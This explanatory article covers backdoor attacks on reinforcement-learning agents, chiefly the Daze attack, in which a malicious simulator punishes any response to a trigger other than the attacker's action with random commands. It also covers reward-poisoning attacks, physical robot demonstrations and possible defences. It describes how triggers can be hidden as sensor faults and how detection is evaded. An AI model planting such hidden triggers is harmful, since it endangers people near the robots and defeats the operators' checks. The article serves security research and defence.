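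SleeperNets proposes an attack of the same name, in which the attacker waits until an episode ends and then rewrites some of the recorded rewards. Because the record shows what followed each action, the attacker can estimate the later consequences and cancel them out. In the idealised version, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the policy chooses a⁺ there, and the value of every ordinary state is the same as in honest training. The attacker needs control of the victim's training process, which the paper argues is realistic, citing a Verizon report that found 5,175 server breaches in 2024.

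A later paper by the same three researchers, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2025), points out that earlier attacks insert rewards far outside a task's natural range and fail once the training software enforces that range. The paper's alternative, Q-Incept, still needs access to the rewards, partly to find out which of the agent's actions led to high or low returns.

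A company that uses an environment-grounded reward can check fairly easily whether an attack has altered it. The reward is a formula, so a separate program can recalculate it from the original states and compare the results.

### Punishing disobedience with random actions

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies the simulator but can neither see nor alter the reward. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the customer's program calculates the reward. The supplier also doesn't know which task the customer will choose, so the attack has to work on nearly any task.

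The Daze attack works because acting at random gives poor results in almost any task. During training, the simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulation continues as if the trigger had not appeared. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for a while. The customer's program then correctly records that the robot made little progress or fell over, and the learning algorithm makes the agent less likely to choose a different action when it next sees the trigger.

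Suppose the simulated drone is 50 m along its route when a red cross appears, and the attacker's chosen command is to descend. If the drone gives that command, the simulator doesn't carry it out, and the drone continues to the goal with a discounted return of about 97.3. If the drone tries to fly on, eight seconds of random commands leave it at 50 m on average and reduce its return to about 93.7. If the random commands fly it into a wall, its return is much lower.

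The drone therefore learns to command a descent at every red cross. Descending has no consequences in the simulator, so the drone never learns what a descent would lead to, but a real drone would come down on whatever was below it.

The reward program works as intended throughout, and recalculating the reward would give the same number. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the attackers who altered hills and wind also taught their victims through accurate rewards, but those victims misbehaved all the time, whereas a drone with a backdoor misbehaves only when somebody displays the trigger.

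### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about this scheme. Let Q_π(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy π afterwards. They call a policy reasonable if in every state

V_π(s) > the average of Q_π(s, a′) over all possible actions a′,

which means that its own choice is better than a random one. Their main assumption is that for every policy that fails this test somewhere, some reasonable policy does better in every state. They also assume that the agent can distinguish the trigger, and the spells of random actions, from anything it observes in ordinary training.

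The first theorem is that any optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears. The second is that any such policy is also optimal in the unaltered simulator. The second follows almost directly from the first, because an agent that always takes the attacker's action when triggered never goes through a random spell, and the rest of the altered simulator works like the unaltered one.

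The main assumption can fail in some states. For example, a drone that faces two equally short ways round a building does no worse by choosing between them at random. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack will usually still work, because the drone will probably reach other states in which random commands make it perform worse.

The theorems hold even if the random spell is very short, but they don't guarantee that training will find an optimal policy, and in the experiments the length mattered. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, the agent took the chosen action after 92.4% of triggers in one set of runs, but after only 40.3% when the spells were an eighth as long. An attacker therefore has to disturb the simulation enough for the agent to learn from it, which also gives the customer more to notice.

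### Results in simulation

The main tests used three standard simulated robots: Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper, and Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target). The trigger appeared in about 1% of training steps. The chosen action set every motor command to −1, the lowest value, which makes the robots fall over or stop moving. A response counted as matching the chosen action if every command was within 0.2 of −1.

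They also built simulated versions of two tasks for physical robots. In Intersection, a wheeled robot has to let another robot cross before driving on. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. The table gives the averages over five training runs with PPO.

| Simulated task | Chosen action after the trigger | Ordinary return with the backdoor | Return after honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
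| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

Half Cheetah's ordinary return was 6% lower with the backdoor. The difference is about one standard deviation of either figure, so it may be due to chance. A customer who has no unaltered version of the simulator also has nothing to compare the lower score with. Hopper and Reacher scored slightly better with the backdoor, but those differences are also within normal variation. Waiter had the largest relative drop, 11%, and its scores varied considerably between runs.

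The random spells made up 2.0% of training steps in Half Cheetah, 0.3% in Hopper and 0.19% in Reacher. Agents trained with a different algorithm, TD3, obeyed at least 99.5% of triggers in all three tasks.

The two older attacks did much worse on these robots, although they could alter the rewards. TrojDRL produced the chosen action after 20% to 66% of triggers, and SleeperNets after less than 8%. But both were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions, so Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous motor commands. On four Atari games, which have short lists of actions, Daze succeeded after 97.6% to 99.9% of triggers, compared with 88.2% to 98.6% for TrojDRL and 99.2% to 100% for the other two attacks. The results also depend on the learning algorithm. With DQN, Daze's success rate on Breakout was only 74.1% when triggers appeared in 0.3% of steps, and 90.1% when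 they appeared in 1%.

For Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher, the trigger was an extra number added to the robot's observations, which nobody could physically show to a real robot. These tests show that an agent can learn to associate a trigger with hidden behaviour, but not that its sensors would detect a physical trigger. The Atari tests used a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, and the last two tasks in the table used a plus-shaped object in front of a depth camera, which measures the distance to objects.

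### The demonstration on real robots

Rathbun and colleagues then transferred the Intersection and Waiter policies to physical robots. They cut a plus shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling as the trigger.

The robot at the intersection normally waited for the other one and then crossed safely, but with the foam in view it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The waiter robot normally carried its ball to the table, about 3 m away. With the foam in view, it turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

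The paper doesn't give a success rate for the physical robots. Its evidence consists of videos, and plots of the robots' speeds in two runs of each task. The 92.3% and 93.2% in the table come from simulation, although the paper lists them under a heading about the real world. The researchers also made the real rooms nearly identical to the simulated ones, with flat walls to hide anything in the background. The demonstration shows that a backdoor trained in simulation can still work with real sensors and motors, but not how reliably it would work in a busy street.

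Rathbun and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, this is the first backdoor attack to transfer to real robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, which appeared a month earlier, in January 2026, also studies backdoors in real-world reinforcement learning and discusses the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, as a test platform. It likewise reports that almost all earlier work had stayed in simulation.

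### Other suppliers

The paper's claim that Daze is the only backdoor attack that doesn't need the reward is too broad. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) had already described one that works through a downloaded opponent. Developers often train a game-playing agent against ready-made opponents. In this attack, the opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it gives the trigger by doing nothing for four steps. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen actions, the opponent deliberately plays badly for a while. This raises the agent's score, so an accurate reward again teaches it to obey the trigger.

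In a boxing game with a 3% trigger rate, the victim responded as intended to 91.3% of triggers when its network had a memory of earlier frames, but to only 35.0% when it saw just the last few frames. The opponent supplied by the attacker has to track its own score and switch between playing well and playing badly, which an ordinary neural network can't do alone, so a developer who accepts only network weights and no accompanying code would probably block this version of the attack.

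As of early October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the Daze experiment and no published reply to it. Neither paper describes a real case of a criminal or hostile company using its method. Liu and colleagues cite attacks on other kinds of software supply chain. They also cite security audits that found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models. Because a vulnerability can be an honest mistake, the audits show to what extent developers accept unchecked software, not how often someone plants a backdoor in it.

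### Checking a simulator for a backdoor

Rathbun and colleagues didn't test a defence against Daze. They advise using open-source or in-house simulators so the code can be inspected, but acknowledge that inspection can miss things. Publishing the code helps only if somebody reviews it and the customer runs the version they reviewed.

Domain randomisation deliberately disturbs observations and commands, so a reviewer who looked for places where the simulator carries out a different command from the one it received would often find legitimate code. A dishonest programmer could also pass off a trigger as a simulated sensor fault. The researchers' own depth camera sometimes reported zero for whole patches of an image when it saw a bright object, and an honest programmer might well add blank patches to the simulated images to reproduce this.

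The Daze attack disturbs commands only after the agent has seen a certain pattern and failed to respond with a certain action, whereas ordinary randomisation normally disturbs them regardless of what the agent has just done. The training records contain plenty of evidence of this timing. The Half Cheetah agent trained for two million steps, so it met about 20,000 triggers and spent about 40,000 steps under random commands.

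But the customer doesn't know the pattern or the action. Testing 100 possible patterns against 20 possible actions takes 2,000 comparisons, and if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, even an unaltered simulator would produce about 20 alarms. The early records are the most useful, because random spells become rare once the agent has learned to obey.

Some existing defences check for triggers while the trained policy is running, but they need clean training data to learn what normal observations look like. A customer whose only simulator is malicious has no clean data. According to Rathbun and colleagues, an attacker can also easily evade these defences by choosing a suitable trigger.

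The customer could get the missing comparison from an unrelated supplier's simulator by starting both simulators in the same state, sending them the same commands and looking for differences. If the trigger appears in 1% of steps, 10,000 steps should include about 100 triggers, and the random commands that follow would often cause a larger difference than the simulators' slightly different models of friction. The customer would have to switch off the randomisation for this test, so the test could miss an attack that the supplier had built into the randomisation.

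Further training in the unaltered simulator may not remove a backdoor that the policy has learned, because the trigger never appears there and so nothing corrects the response. Liu and colleagues tried a similar remedy, training a backdoored agent for 128,000 more steps against normal opponents. The share of triggers that set off the backdoor fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

Discarding the policy and training a new one from scratch in the trusted simulator would be safer. But *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that exploits a flaw in another component of the training software and survives complete retraining. A company that replaced only the simulator could therefore train the same kind of backdoor into its new policy.
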